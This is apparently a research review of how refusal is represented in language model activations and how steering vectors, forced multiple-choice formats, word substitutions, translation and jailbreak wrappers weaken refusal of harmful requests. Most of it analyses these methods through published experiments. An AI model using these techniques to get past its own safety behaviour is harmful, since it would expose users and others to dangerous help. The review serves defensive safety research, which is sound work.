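A single direction in a model's activations is an imperfect predictor of whether the model will refuse. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) examined 70 harmful prompts, of which Qwen2.5 1.5B refused 41 and answered 29 under a mild attack. A randomly chosen refused prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen answered one 73% of the time on the best single direction, and about 85% of the time on a classifier using the whole activation. The sample is small, and SmolLM2 1.7B, a model from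 another family, showed no such gain.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that the refusal direction does not measure harm, even though it comes from contrasting harmful with harmless prompts. They found a distinct harmfulness direction, and steering along it led models to interpret harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of harmfulness. A model can therefore represent a request as harmless and still refuse it. *HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable, and presents a fine-tuning method that couples them because jailbreak prompts suppress both before the model begins its answer.

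Kwon had drawn a similar conclusion from a low cosine similarity, about 0.1, between a harm direction and a refusal direction computed on XSTest, but later withdrew it. The mismatch between harm and refusal on XSTest comes mostly from models refusing harmless prompts that contain alarming words, so the supposed refusal direction partly reflected vocabulary. This is a good reason to distrust cosine similarity alone, but the steering evidence from Zhao and colleagues does not depend on it.

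### The same question in open and multiple-choice form

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied how changing a question's format, but not its content, affects the refusal direction. They used WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark of 3,668 four-option questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. To make open-ended versions, they deleted the options and reworded the 830 questions that referred to them, for example changing "Which of the following genes" to "What genes".

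Llama 3.1 8B received each open-ended question ten times and Qwen3 8B received each eight times, and the responses were searched for refusal phrases. Llama refused in about 10% of all attempts, but it refused some questions more than half the time. When the questions were multiple choice, it almost never refused even these and picked a letter instead. It was about as accurate on them as on questions it had never refused.

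The two formats had different scoring rules. A multiple-choice question counted as refused if the most likely next token was anything other than A, B, C or D. This rule is more likely to overcount refusals than undercount them, so it can't explain why they disappeared.

To see where the formats diverge, Epifantsev and colleagues used a tuned lens, which estimates the model's next token from the activation at each layer. Llama began 99.5% of its refusals with "I", compared with 1.7% of its other answers, so they used the probability of "I" as a proxy for refusal. On open questions that Llama mostly refused, this probability rose gradually from about layer 11. On the multiple-choice versions, it stayed near zero, while the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18.

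They also measured the cosine similarity between Llama's activations and a refusal direction at layer 11, where that direction was most pronounced:

| Input | Cosine with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmful reference prompts | 0.34 |
| Mostly refused questions, open | 0.11–0.12 |
| The same questions, multiple choice | 0.035–0.038 |
| Benign control prompts | 0.03 |

Epifantsev and colleagues call this a threefold suppression, but the drop is larger relative to the benign control. The open questions exceed the control by roughly 0.085 and the multiple-choice versions by less than 0.01, so changing the format removes about nine tenths of the excess. Even the open questions are only about a quarter of the way from the benign control to the harmful reference, possibly because the direction came from a different dataset, BeaverTails.

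For the causal test, Epifantsev and colleagues ranked attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by how much each contributed directly to the scores of the four answer letters. They then disabled the top ten on held-out questions that Llama mostly refused in open form. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the refusal proxy rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling ten random heads in the same layers changed almost nothing.

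Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that choosing a letter suppresses refusal. The head test gives that account only modest support, for two reasons:

- Next-token probabilities sum to one, so lowering the letter's probability must raise others. The random heads barely affected the letter, so they do not control for this. A better control would lower the letter's probability by the same amount in some other way.
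- The disabled heads are in layers 24 to 31, but the cosine is already low at layer 11, before the letter emerges. Those heads cannot have caused the early gap.

It seems more likely that the format weakens the refusal signal early and that the letter heads then outweigh what remains of it. The restored refusal was small, and it did not appear when the system prompt required an answer of only a letter.

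The clearest result is that the refusal proxy fell sharply only when Llama was told to reply with just a letter. When Llama saw only a question and its options, the proxy stayed at about 0.5 for questions that it mostly refused in open form. It stayed between 0.34 and 0.52 when a sentence described the task as multiple choice, but fell to about 0.05 with the letter-only instruction. This held for three wordings of the instruction, in either the system prompt or the user's message. Part of the drop may come from Llama following the instruction, which also rules out a written refusal.

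The evidence from Qwen3 8B is weaker. The model refused only about 1% of open attempts, which left 67 refused questions for the cosine comparison, and the cosines were near zero in both formats. Disabling its letter heads did not bring refusal back. But the tuned lens showed the same pattern as in Llama. Refusal built up gradually on open questions. On multiple-choice questions, the refusal proxy stayed near zero and the correct letter's probability jumped between layers 22 and 25. The letter-only instruction also had a similar effect.

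### Forced choice in other models

Multiple-choice questions also weaken refusal in larger models. For *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 harmful questions in Chinese and English, each with four harmful options and no option to refuse. They tested 14 models on these questions in seven formats, from an open question to increasingly demanding forms of choice. A response counted as a failure if the model endorsed or justified a harmful option, or gave harmful help in some other way, but not if it gave only a letter.

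On the Chinese questions, GPT-4o's failure rate rose from 1% on open questions to 31% when it had to choose an option and explain the choice. DeepSeek V3.2's rose from 0% to 72%. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 failed much less often, at 1.7% and 5.7%, although both failed far more often on questions written by other models. Under a stricter measure that counted only answers with concrete harmful detail, the average failure rate across models rose from about 5% to just over 50% in both languages.

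These failures occurred even though the prompt asked for an explanation, so an instruction to answer with only a letter cannot be the sole cause. The answer options may also contribute, because they supply harmful content that the model would otherwise have to produce. When Chen and colleagues added an option to refuse, failures fell substantially in several of the more capable models, often to near zero. Those models could apparently still recognise that they should refuse, but tended not to refuse when the format didn't include that option.

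Epifantsev and colleagues also cite *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) for shifts of 5 to 20 percentage points between open questions and multiple choice. That experiment tested five models on 220 matched items. The models got better safety scores on open questions than on multiple choice, by 4.8 points for social bias, 5.7 for truthfulness and 19.6 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). On general knowledge, they scored 9.2 points higher with multiple choice.

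Gringras points out that the gaps reflect scoring as well as format, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open ones. The experiment is good evidence that safety scores depend on format, but because none of the items tested refusal or hazardous knowledge, it provides no independent evidence that refusal is lost.

### Does refusal follow harm or vocabulary?

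If refusal mostly followed alarming words, a paraphrase could switch it off without touching the harm. Kwon tested this by crossing harmful content with alarming vocabulary in Qwen2.5 1.5B, with 120 prompts in each cell. The refusal rates were:

| | Alarming words | No alarming words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless request | 59% | 8% |

A logistic regression that models the log-odds of refusal as the sum of the effects of harm and alarming vocabulary gave coefficients of 5.12 for harm and 2.20 for vocabulary. In this model, harm multiplies the odds of refusal by about 167, and alarming words multiply them by about 9.

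The harm coefficient of 5.12 is less informative than it looks because the model refused every harmful prompt. In that situation, an ordinary logistic regression increases the coefficient without limit, so the reported value must depend on some penalty or stopping rule in the fitting. The vocabulary coefficient does not isolate the effect of vocabulary, as Kwon acknowledges. The alarming harmless prompts came from XSTest and the plain ones from Alpaca, an instruction dataset, so they also differ in other ways.

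Kwon's rerun on SmolLM2, which refuses less often, is more useful. SmolLM2 refused 66% of harmful prompts with alarming words and 59% of those without. Harm still mattered far more than vocabulary, multiplying the odds of refusal by about 17 (coefficient 2.83), compared with about 1.7 for vocabulary (coefficient 0.55). But the prompts with and without alarming words were different requests, so neither experiment shows what happens when someone rewords a given request.

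In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) added or replaced single words in prompts to eight models of up to 27 billion parameters. Appending one off-topic, harm-related word to 130 harmful prompts that the models had answered raised refusal by 10 to 49 points, depending on the model. In harmless prompts that the models had refused, replacing one influential word with a synonym lowered refusal by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an uninfluential word changed it by at most 2 points.

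A similar substitution of synonyms in harmful prompts lowered refusal by 8 to 23 points, though about a quarter of these prompts had no synonym that both kept the meaning and lacked a harmful association. Language models, rather than human annotators, checked whether the synonyms preserved the meaning.

Zhang and colleagues traced the effect to a direction. They appended harm-related words and neutral words of matched length to 96 prompts, and split the difference in activation for prompt $p$ and word pair $w$ into four parts:

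$$D_{pw} = \mu + A_p + B_w + I_{pw}$$

Here $\mu$ is the shift common to all prompts and words, $A_p$ depends on the prompt, $B_w$ depends on the word, and $I_{pw}$ is the remainder. In Qwen3.5 4B, at one of the two tokens just before the answer, the common shift accounted for 30% of the squared length and the word-specific part for 15%. Different harm-related words therefore shift the activation in much the same way. Adding 1.5 times the common shift to the original prompts raised refusal by 4 to 39 points across the eight models, while adding random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

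Kwon's results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues. A single word adds a certain amount to the log-odds of refusal, but its effect on the refusal rate depends on how likely the model already was to refuse. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a refusal rate of 50% to 73%, but it raises a rate of 99% only to 99.6%. Zhang and colleagues chose many prompts that models refused inconsistently, where one word can change the outcome. Kwon's first model refused every harmful prompt, so any effect of vocabulary was not visible in its refusal rate. Refusal probably depends mainly on harm, with wording deciding many borderline cases.

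### Transfer across languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) machine-translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages. Removing the English refusal direction made models much more likely to comply with harmful requests in the other languages. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had about the same effect, and compliance generally approached or exceeded 90%.

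The models' own refusals were much less consistent across languages. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues found that the refusal directions of different languages were roughly parallel, but that harmful and harmless prompts were often poorly separated outside English. A language can therefore have nearly the same refusal direction as English even though few of its harmful prompts lie far enough along that direction to cause a refusal.

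Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study, meaning one with little text and few tools for training models. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and tested Qwen2.5 14B. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse:

| Language | No intervention | English refusal direction added |
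|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% |

Ivanova describes the effect in Bashkir and Tajik as partial. Adding the refusal direction reduced compliance by 47 and 49 points in those languages, about twice as much as in Belarusian, but the model still answered two in five harmful requests. Some of those answers may be harmless, because the measure counts anything other than a refusal as compliance, including a confused reply in a language the model handles poorly.

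Reverse transfer failed. Removing a direction computed from Bashkir prompts left English compliance at 6%, compared with a normal rate of about 5%. Removing the Bashkir or Tajik direction did not reliably weaken refusal even in its own language. The model seldom refuses in these languages, so the harmful and harmless prompts offer little contrast for computing a refusal direction.

### Implications for a defence

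Some of these results come from models with a refusal direction added, so they apply directly to a defence that adds one. Others come from unmodified models, so applying them to such a defence requires inference.

| Result | A defence that adds the direction | A defence that reads the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal has several directions | Measured: at high strength it refuses nearly everything, harmless requests included | Inferred: a direction from one category of refusal may miss others |
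| Harmfulness is separate from refusal | Measured: it tends to produce refusal without changing the model's judgement of harm | Inferred: it flags harmless requests that the model is about to refuse |
| A letter-only instruction suppresses refusal | Inferred: a strength tuned on open questions may be too weak | Inferred: it misses questions that it would flag in open form |
| Single words shift refusal | Inferred: a strength that works for one wording may fail for a synonym | Measured: one synonym lowered the average score by 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations |
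| The English direction transfers unevenly | Measured: it protects well in Belarusian and poorly in Bashkir and Tajik | Inferred: it makes more errors where harmful and harmless prompts lie close together |

The synonym result in the fourth row uses the word-based direction from Zhang and colleagues, which need not coincide with the usual refusal direction.

The cosines from Llama show how a defence that flags prompts above a cosine threshold could fail. A threshold of 0.07 would flag the average mostly refused question in open form but miss the same question as multiple choice. A threshold of 0.035 would be just above the benign average of 0.03, so many harmless prompts would probably exceed it. These averages cannot give actual error rates. A low cosine also doesn't mean that the model no longer represents the harm, and a probe trained to detect harmful content might still find it elsewhere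 in the activation.

Epifantsev and colleagues report controls for adding the refusal direction that use ordinary instructions. A simple experiment is still missing for defences that add the direction, which is to count refusals when it is added while the model answers multiple-choice questions.

The closest evidence is in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026), which tested the refusal direction against a competing vector for a compliant persona. Adding the persona vector at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B cut refusal of harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%. Also adding the refusal direction at layer 14 raised refusal only to 2.6%. Adding it at layer 22 instead raised refusal to 42.8%, and adding it at both layers 22 and 24 raised refusal to 65.5%.

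Zhong and Li's result may not apply to multiple choice, because the competing influence in that experiment was a vector, not a change of format. But it shows that later layers can override a refusal signal added early. In the same Llama model, the heads that write the answer letter are in layers 24 to 31, so a developer who adds the refusal direction around the middle of the model should check whether it still has any effect when the prompt requires a letter.

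## Steering against over-refusal and its effect on wrapped requests

A developer whose model refuses too much can steer it away from refusal, with the aim that it will help someone who wants a realistic prop knife for a play but still refuse someone who wants a bomb. The obvious check is to count how many harmful requests the steered model refuses. Steered models often pass this check but refuse far fewer of the same requests when they are placed inside a wrapper.

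### Three kinds of specificity

Goyal and Daumé III (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, call an intervention specific if it changes the target behaviour and nothing else. They measure "nothing else" in three ways:

- General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities stay intact. The tests were perplexity (how predictable the model's text is), general knowledge and school mathematics.
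- Control specificity means that closely related behaviour stays intact. When the target is over-refusal, the related behaviour is refusing plainly worded harmful requests.
- Robust specificity means that the related behaviour also stays intact when the inputs shift, as when a wrapper surrounds each harmful request.

Goyal and Daumé III reviewed 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks, of which two measured control specificity and none robust specificity.

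They tested four chat models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 256 training examples and five ways of steering:

- Difference in means contrasts helpful answers with refusals of harmless requests.
- A linear probe trained on the same two sets supplies its weights as the vector.
- A supervised steering vector comes from direct optimisation to make the desired answers more likely.
- ReFT-r1 combines the probe's objective with the supervised one and scales its push to the input.
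- Partial orthogonalisation computes a direction for false refusals, subtracts its overlap with the direction for genuine refusals, and removes the remainder from the model's activations.

In the main experiments, every method also had a safeguard that Goyal and Daumé III call explicit control. For the first four methods, they added harmful requests paired with refusals to the examples of desired behaviour. The fifth has this control built in because it subtracts the genuine refusal direction.

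The final test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set. It presented the requests first alone and then after each of 25 wrappers that people had shared online, for a total of 2,500 wrapped prompts. Any loss of refusal therefore came from the added text.

### Llama 3.1 8B

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The first two columns show the share of harmless requests that sound alarming that the model answered, on a test set resembling the training data (PHTest) and on a harder one (OR-Bench). The last two show safety, defined as one minus the harm score that the guard model Llama Guard 2 gave the responses. The rows below the baseline show changes from it.

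| | PHTest | OR-Bench | Harmful, plain | Harmful, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Difference in means | +0.08 | +0.15 | −0.04 | −0.28 |
| Linear probe | +0.10 | +0.32 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Supervised vector | +0.04 | −0.21 | +0.01 | −0.19 |
| ReFT-r1 | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.03 | −0.23 |
| Partial orthogonalisation | +0.09 | +0.57 | −0.03 | −0.25 |

On plain requests, only the linear probe caused a statistically significant loss of safety. Knowledge and mathematics scores barely changed. A developer who saw only these results could reasonably deploy any of the other four methods, and would probably choose partial orthogonalisation, which got the model to answer every prompt in the harder harmless set.

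On wrapped requests, all five methods reduced safety substantially, from 0.55 to between 0.25 and 0.36. Goyal and Daumé III describe this as a drop of 35–55%, which is relative to the 0.55 baseline; the absolute drop is 19 to 30 points. The wrappers had already lowered the unsteered model's safety by 42 points, so steering made an existing weakness worse.

The supervised vector reduced safety the least, but it made the model refuse more of the harder harmless requests, even though it was meant to prevent such refusals.

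Wrapped safety fell less in the other models, by 5 to 18 points in Qwen2.5 7B, 8 to 15 in Llama 3.2 3B and 10 to 16 in Gemma 2 2B. The 5-point loss in Qwen came from a supervised vector that also lowered the model's knowledge score by 29 points, so the small loss is not a good reason to use that vector.

These figures are averages over 25 wrappers, so they don't show whether steering helped on most wrappers a little or on a few a great deal. Because the 2,500 prompts use only 25 wrappers, they are weaker evidence about wrappers in general than their number suggests. The judge is also a model and may be sensitive to form, though the same judge scored both the steered and unsteered answers.

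### Why wrapped requests suffer more

Goyal and Daumé III offer a geometric explanation. They plotted Qwen2.5 7B's layer 20 activations at the last token of each prompt, along the two directions of greatest variation. Wrapped harmful requests lay much closer to the harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. A vector that pushes activations towards the harmless, compliant region therefore doesn't have to move them as far when the request is wrapped.

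Suppose a model refuses any request whose internal score is above zero. In this made-up example, a plain harmful request scores 4, an over-refused harmless one scores 1, and a wrapped harmful one scores 0.5. Steering that subtracts 1.5 from every score leaves 2.5, −0.5 and −1. The model still refuses the plain harmful request and now answers the harmless one, as intended, but it also answers the wrapped one. Subtracting less would not help, because any amount large enough to make the model answer the harmless request also makes it answer the wrapped one, which scores lower.

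The usual way of choosing a steering strength does nothing to prevent this. Goyal and Daumé III picked the strength that gave the largest gap between compliance with harmless requests and with plain harmful ones. In the invented example, any push between 1 and 4 would satisfy that rule.

If this explanation is right, steering may not interact with wrappers in any special way. The Llama 3.1 8B results are close to what a uniform drop in the log-odds of a safe response would produce. A drop of 1 takes a safety score of 0.97 to 0.92 and a score of 0.55 to 0.31, losses of 5 and 24 points. The five methods averaged losses of 4 and 25. The plain test may look reassuring mainly because the model starts so far from complying.

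Llama 3.2 3B fits the same pattern. Before steering, the wrappers hardly affected it (0.92, against 0.95 on plain requests). Steering with the linear probe then lowered both scores by 8 points.

A uniform push can't explain Gemma's results, because all five methods raised its safety on plain requests by 4 points but lowered it on wrapped ones. The 4-point gain is only about four requests, and the methods were tested on the same prompts, so it could be chance. Or the vectors may affect wrapped prompts differently from plain ones, because the effect of a push depends on the activation it is applied to.

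The plot is fairly weak evidence. A long role-play changes much about a prompt besides its apparent harmfulness, and the two directions of greatest variation may not be the ones that control refusal. A better test would check whether steering most often turns refusals into answers for the wrapped requests closest to the harmless ones.

### Steering for faithfulness to supplied text

Goyal and Daumé III found a similar failure in a case that has nothing to do with refusal. Models that receive a passage along with a question sometimes ignore it and answer from memory. The researchers steered the same four models to follow the passage when it contradicts what the model remembers. (This differs from steering for factual truth, since the passages were deliberately altered.)

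In the control test, the questions came with no passage. For the robustness test, the researchers wrote passages that were on the right topic but did not answer the question. For example, a question about who won the 1994 college basketball championship came with a passage naming the 1996 winner.

In Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised the share of answers that followed the altered passage from 35% to between 52% and 57%. Accuracy without a passage stayed within 6 points of its original 49%, but accuracy with an irrelevant passage fell from 46% to between 21% and 25%. The smaller models started with lower accuracy and lost most of it, with Gemma falling from 14% to between 1% and 4%.

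This failure is less surprising than the loss of refusal. Every passage in the training data contained the desired answer, so the data did not distinguish using a passage when it is relevant from always taking the answer from it. The vectors seem to have captured the second, simpler rule. An irrelevant passage also adds new information, whereas a wrapper leaves the request unchanged, so this result is better evidence of how narrow training data limits a vector than of sensitivity to form.

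### Vectors built for other purposes

Steering vectors can weaken refusal even when they target other traits. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, built difference-in-means vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, in six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the steered models 100 harmful requests, either plain or in one of two simple templates. One template specifies how the answer should begin, and the other prohibits refusal language.

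On plain requests, steering usually changed the share of harmful answers by less than 15 points. With the templates, steering with some traits changed it by more than 30 points, and the largest rise was 57 and the largest fall 50. The direction was hard to guess from the trait. Steering towards sycophancy generally produced more harmful answers, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AIs produced fewer.

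A vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicted its effect much better than its meaning did. For each model, Li and colleagues compared each vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction with how fast harmful answers increased as steering got stronger. With the template that dictates an opening, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models, so vectors pointing away from refusal made that template more effective. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, showed this relationship only with the other template (−0.94). The pattern is consistent, but each correlation rests on only nine vectors.

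The overlap appears to cause only part of the damage. When Li and colleagues subtracted the refusal component from each vector before adding the vector to the model, the average change in harmful answers shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. In Qwen2.5 14B, with the template that dictates an opening, the change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

Overlap with the refusal direction is therefore a good warning sign but only a small part of the cause. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves several directions, which agrees with the evidence from the previous section, or that later layers recreate the removed component. Vectors with a large overlap may also share some other property that causes most of the harm.

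Steering can also fail on plain requests. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built one vector to make models more compliant and another to make them answer in JSON, a structured data format, using only harmless instructions for both. The compliance vector raised the rate of harmful answers to plain requests from 2% to 38.5% in Llama 3 8B. The JSON vector, which has no obvious connection to safety, raised it from 0% to 11.5% in Llama 2 7B. When an automated attack rewrote the requests, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 77% of them without steering, 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. Developers therefore can't assume good results on plain requests, and those in the experiments by Goyal and Daumé III probably depend partly on the steering strength used.

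Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) report in *The Rogue Scalpel* that adding even a random vector can raise harmful compliance from 0% to between 2% and 27%.

### Control examples and orthogonal projection

Safety fell on wrapped requests even though all five methods had explicit control. Goyal and Daumé III also ran four of the methods without it, and in Llama 3.1 8B those four lost an average of 29 points on wrapped requests, compared with 25 with control. Most of that difference came from the supervised vector, which had become more prone to over-refusal. Control examples can change the vector's direction, but a fixed vector still pushes harmful and harmless requests the same way.

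Orthogonal projection is a more precise attempt at the same thing. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, compute a false refusal vector $w$ from harmless requests that look harmful, and a genuine refusal vector $v$ (scaled here to length one) from harmful requests. They then subtract the overlap:

$$w' = w - \lambda\,(v \cdot w)\,v$$

When $\lambda = 1$, $w'$ is perpendicular to $v$, so removing $w'$ from an activation does not change the genuine refusal component. A smaller $\lambda$ leaves some overlap between the two vectors and makes the model more permissive.

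The method works well on plain requests. Llama 2 7B originally complied with 2.3% of harmful requests and 14.8% of the harder harmless ones. Removing the unprojected vector $w$ raised these rates to 46.1% and 100%. Removing the projected vector $w'$ gave 3.1% and 65.6%, so the projection kept most of the gain on harmless requests and nearly all of the safety.

Goyal and Daumé III tested this method as partial orthogonalisation. It lowered safety on wrapped requests by 25 points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 9 to 12 points in the other three models. This may be because $v$ comes from plain harmful requests. If a wrapper has already weakened the component along $v$, the remaining refusal may depend on other directions. The projection protects only $v$, so $w'$ may still include some of those directions.

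*OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) optimises a vector so that the steered model matches one reference model on harmless prompts and another on harmful ones. The initial vector, which adds refusal, cut harmful answers in Qwen2.5 7B from 32.5% to 14.1% but made the model refuse more harmless requests. The optimised vector restored answers to harmless requests, but harmful answers rose to 27.5%, reversing most of the safety gain. All the harmful test prompts were direct requests, so the experiment provides no evidence about wrapped ones.

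### Tuning on known wrappers

An obvious next step is to include wrapped requests in the training data. Goyal and Daumé III consider this and warn that it may not work for new attacks. They cite *AlphaSteer* (2025), which replaces the fixed vector with a push that depends on the activation:

$$h' = h + \Delta h$$

Here $\Delta$ is a learned matrix. Training constrains it so that $\Delta h$ is close to zero for harmless requests and close to a refusal direction for malicious ones. This avoids the main weakness of a fixed vector, and *AlphaSteer* reports better results than earlier steering methods against many kinds of jailbreak. But this method could fail for the same geometric reason that fixed vectors do. If a new wrapper moves a harmful request into the space that harmless activations occupy, the constraint makes $\Delta h$ nearly zero.

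*Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) provides the best evidence that tuning can carry over to new attacks. Its method searches for the single direction whose removal from a steering vector most improves safety, rather than subtracting a known refusal direction. The vector must keep its intended effect, and the model must not refuse harmless requests more often. The training prompts included plain harmful requests and three wrappers, and the test added three automated attacks not used in training. The table shows the average percentage of harmful answers across all seven conditions and three steered traits.

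| Model | No steering | Steered | Refusal direction subtracted | Learned direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The correction also worked on the unfamiliar attacks. In Llama, steering had raised their success by 8 to 14 points, while the corrected vectors raised it by at most 2. When Li and Kasneci dropped both constraints for one trait in Llama, harmful answers fell slightly further, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points.

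This is a strong result, but it may not solve the problem of over-refusal steering. The steered traits were corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness, none of which requires the model to refuse less. Steering against over-refusal is meant to weaken refusal in some cases, so the useful and dangerous parts of the vector may be much harder to separate.

The other reason is that the correction has mostly been tested on attacks that Llama could already resist. Unsteered Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers in at most 4.7% of cases in every condition Li and Kasneci tested, while the same model had a safety score of only 0.55 on the wrappers Goyal and Daumé III used. The two papers used different judges, which may account for part of the gap. The natural next experiment is to apply the correction to an over-refusal vector and test it on the 25 wrappers that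 Llama could not resist.

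## Truthfulness steering and the stability of truth directions

Developers can also steer a model towards true answers. The most common baseline in later work is Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They worked mainly with LLaMA 7B, an early open model, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to trigger common misconceptions. A probe on the model's activations classified answers to these questions as true or false about 40 percentage points more accurately than the model answered the questions. The two figures are not quite comparable, since a probe that guesses between true and false is right half the time. But the gap suggested that the model represented some truths it failed to state, and that shifting its activations in the right direction might lead it to state them.

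### How Inference-Time Intervention works

ITI acts on individual attention heads, in five steps.

1. Pair each question with its true and false reference answers, run all 5,918 pairs through the model, and record the output of every head at the last token.
2. Train a separate linear probe on each head. Many heads were no better than chance, and the best classified 83.3% of held-out pairs correctly.
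3. Keep the most accurate heads (48 in LLaMA 7B).
4. For each of these heads, compute the difference in means between true and false pairs. Scale it to length one to get a direction $\theta$, and measure the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the head's output along it.
5. While the model writes its answer, shift the output $z$ of each chosen head at every new token:

$$z' = z + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

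Li and colleagues set the strength $\alpha$ to 15 or 20, so the shift is that many times the head's normal variation along the direction. The shift is the same for every prompt, so ITI also adds a fixed vector.

Step 4 could also use the probe's weights as the direction, as Le and Le did in their persona tests. Li and colleagues tried both the probe's weights and the difference in means, and got clearly better answers with the difference in means.

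They scored TruthfulQA in two formats. In one, the model writes an answer, and a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 judges whether it is truthful and whether it is informative. In the other, they compare the probabilities the model assigns to the reference answers and count a success if a true one ranks first. The table gives percentages without and with ITI. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions.

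| Model | Written: truthful | Written: truthful and informative | True answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 31.6 → 45.1 | 30.5 → 42.3 | 25.7 → 28.8 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 → 66.6 | 32.5 → 65.1 | 27.8 → 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 → 88.6 | 51.5 → 74.0 | 33.3 → 38.9 |

ITI raised the combined score for written answers by 12 to 33 points but the ranking score by only 3 to 6 points. When Li and colleagues computed the directions from just 5% of the questions, the combined score still rose by 13 points, while the ranking score rose only from 25.7% to 25.9%. The effect of ITI therefore depended heavily on the answer format, even when the wording of the questions stayed the same.

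Part of the difference may come from evasive answers, because "I have no comment" counts as truthful. The combined score is the truthful score times the informative score, so the table implies that Vicuna's share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. Alpaca's share hardly changed, so evasion cannot explain its gain. The effect of steering may also accumulate as the model writes, since each altered token affects the next.

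Li and colleagues also applied the LLaMA 7B directions unchanged to three other question sets. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real search queries), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a test of school and university subjects. This is mildly encouraging because the questions differ in source, subject and phrasing. But in all three tests the model chose among candidate answers, so the results don't show whether the much larger gains on answers the model writes itself also transfer.

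### Few tests on reworded questions

Very few studies seem to test ITI, or methods derived from it, on different wordings of the same factual questions. Later papers mostly compare methods on TruthfulQA's two standard tasks. *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025), for instance, reports better results than ITI on both tasks and raises the combined score of Llama 2 Chat 13B from 51.9% to 60.7%. *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (2025) compares several other successors on the same tasks. A higher score on these tasks does not necessarily mean that a method is less sensitive to wording.

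The closest paraphrase test uses a somewhat different kind of direction. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and one on plausible wrong answers. A linear probe separated the activations of the two copies almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.9997. AUC is the probability that a random item from one class scores higher than a random item from the other, so 0.5 is chance and a value below 0.5 means the probe orders the classes backwards.

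Zolfaghari kept the direction fixed and tested it on 106 held-out questions reworded in three ways: with synonyms, with a different sentence structure, and by translation into another language and back. The AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 in every model.

Two results give reason to doubt that the change in wording caused this apparent, almost total failure. A probe trained on the same TruthfulQA data kept an AUC above 0.99 on MMLU in four of the five models, although MMLU questions differ from TruthfulQA questions far more than synonym paraphrases do. Replacing words with synonyms also did about as much damage as back-translation, although a larger change in wording should usually do more. Something else about the paraphrase test may have lowered the scores. Running the same 106 questions through the same procedure in their original wording would show whether it did.

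The probe also distinguishes between two fine-tuned copies of a model rather than between true and false statements within one model. Copies fine-tuned on random data, which did not differ in honesty, were just as easy to tell apart, though the direction that separated them was nearly perpendicular to the first.

Zolfaghari also tried steering with the honesty direction on 60 questions in their original wording, but the result was inconclusive. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering by one unit either toward or away from honesty raised the rate of wrong answers from 53% to about 80%. Much of the steered text that Zolfaghari inspected was just a few tokens repeated, so the scores are weak evidence about honesty.

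### The brittleness study

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether models still separate true from false statements internally when the text looks unusual. They trained new probes on each altered version of the statements. A fixed probe can fail just because its direction no longer fits the altered text, but if a newly trained probe also fails, the information itself has become harder to extract.

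They tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from four families (OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3), and measured separation in three ways:

- A linear probe reads the activation at the statement's last token.
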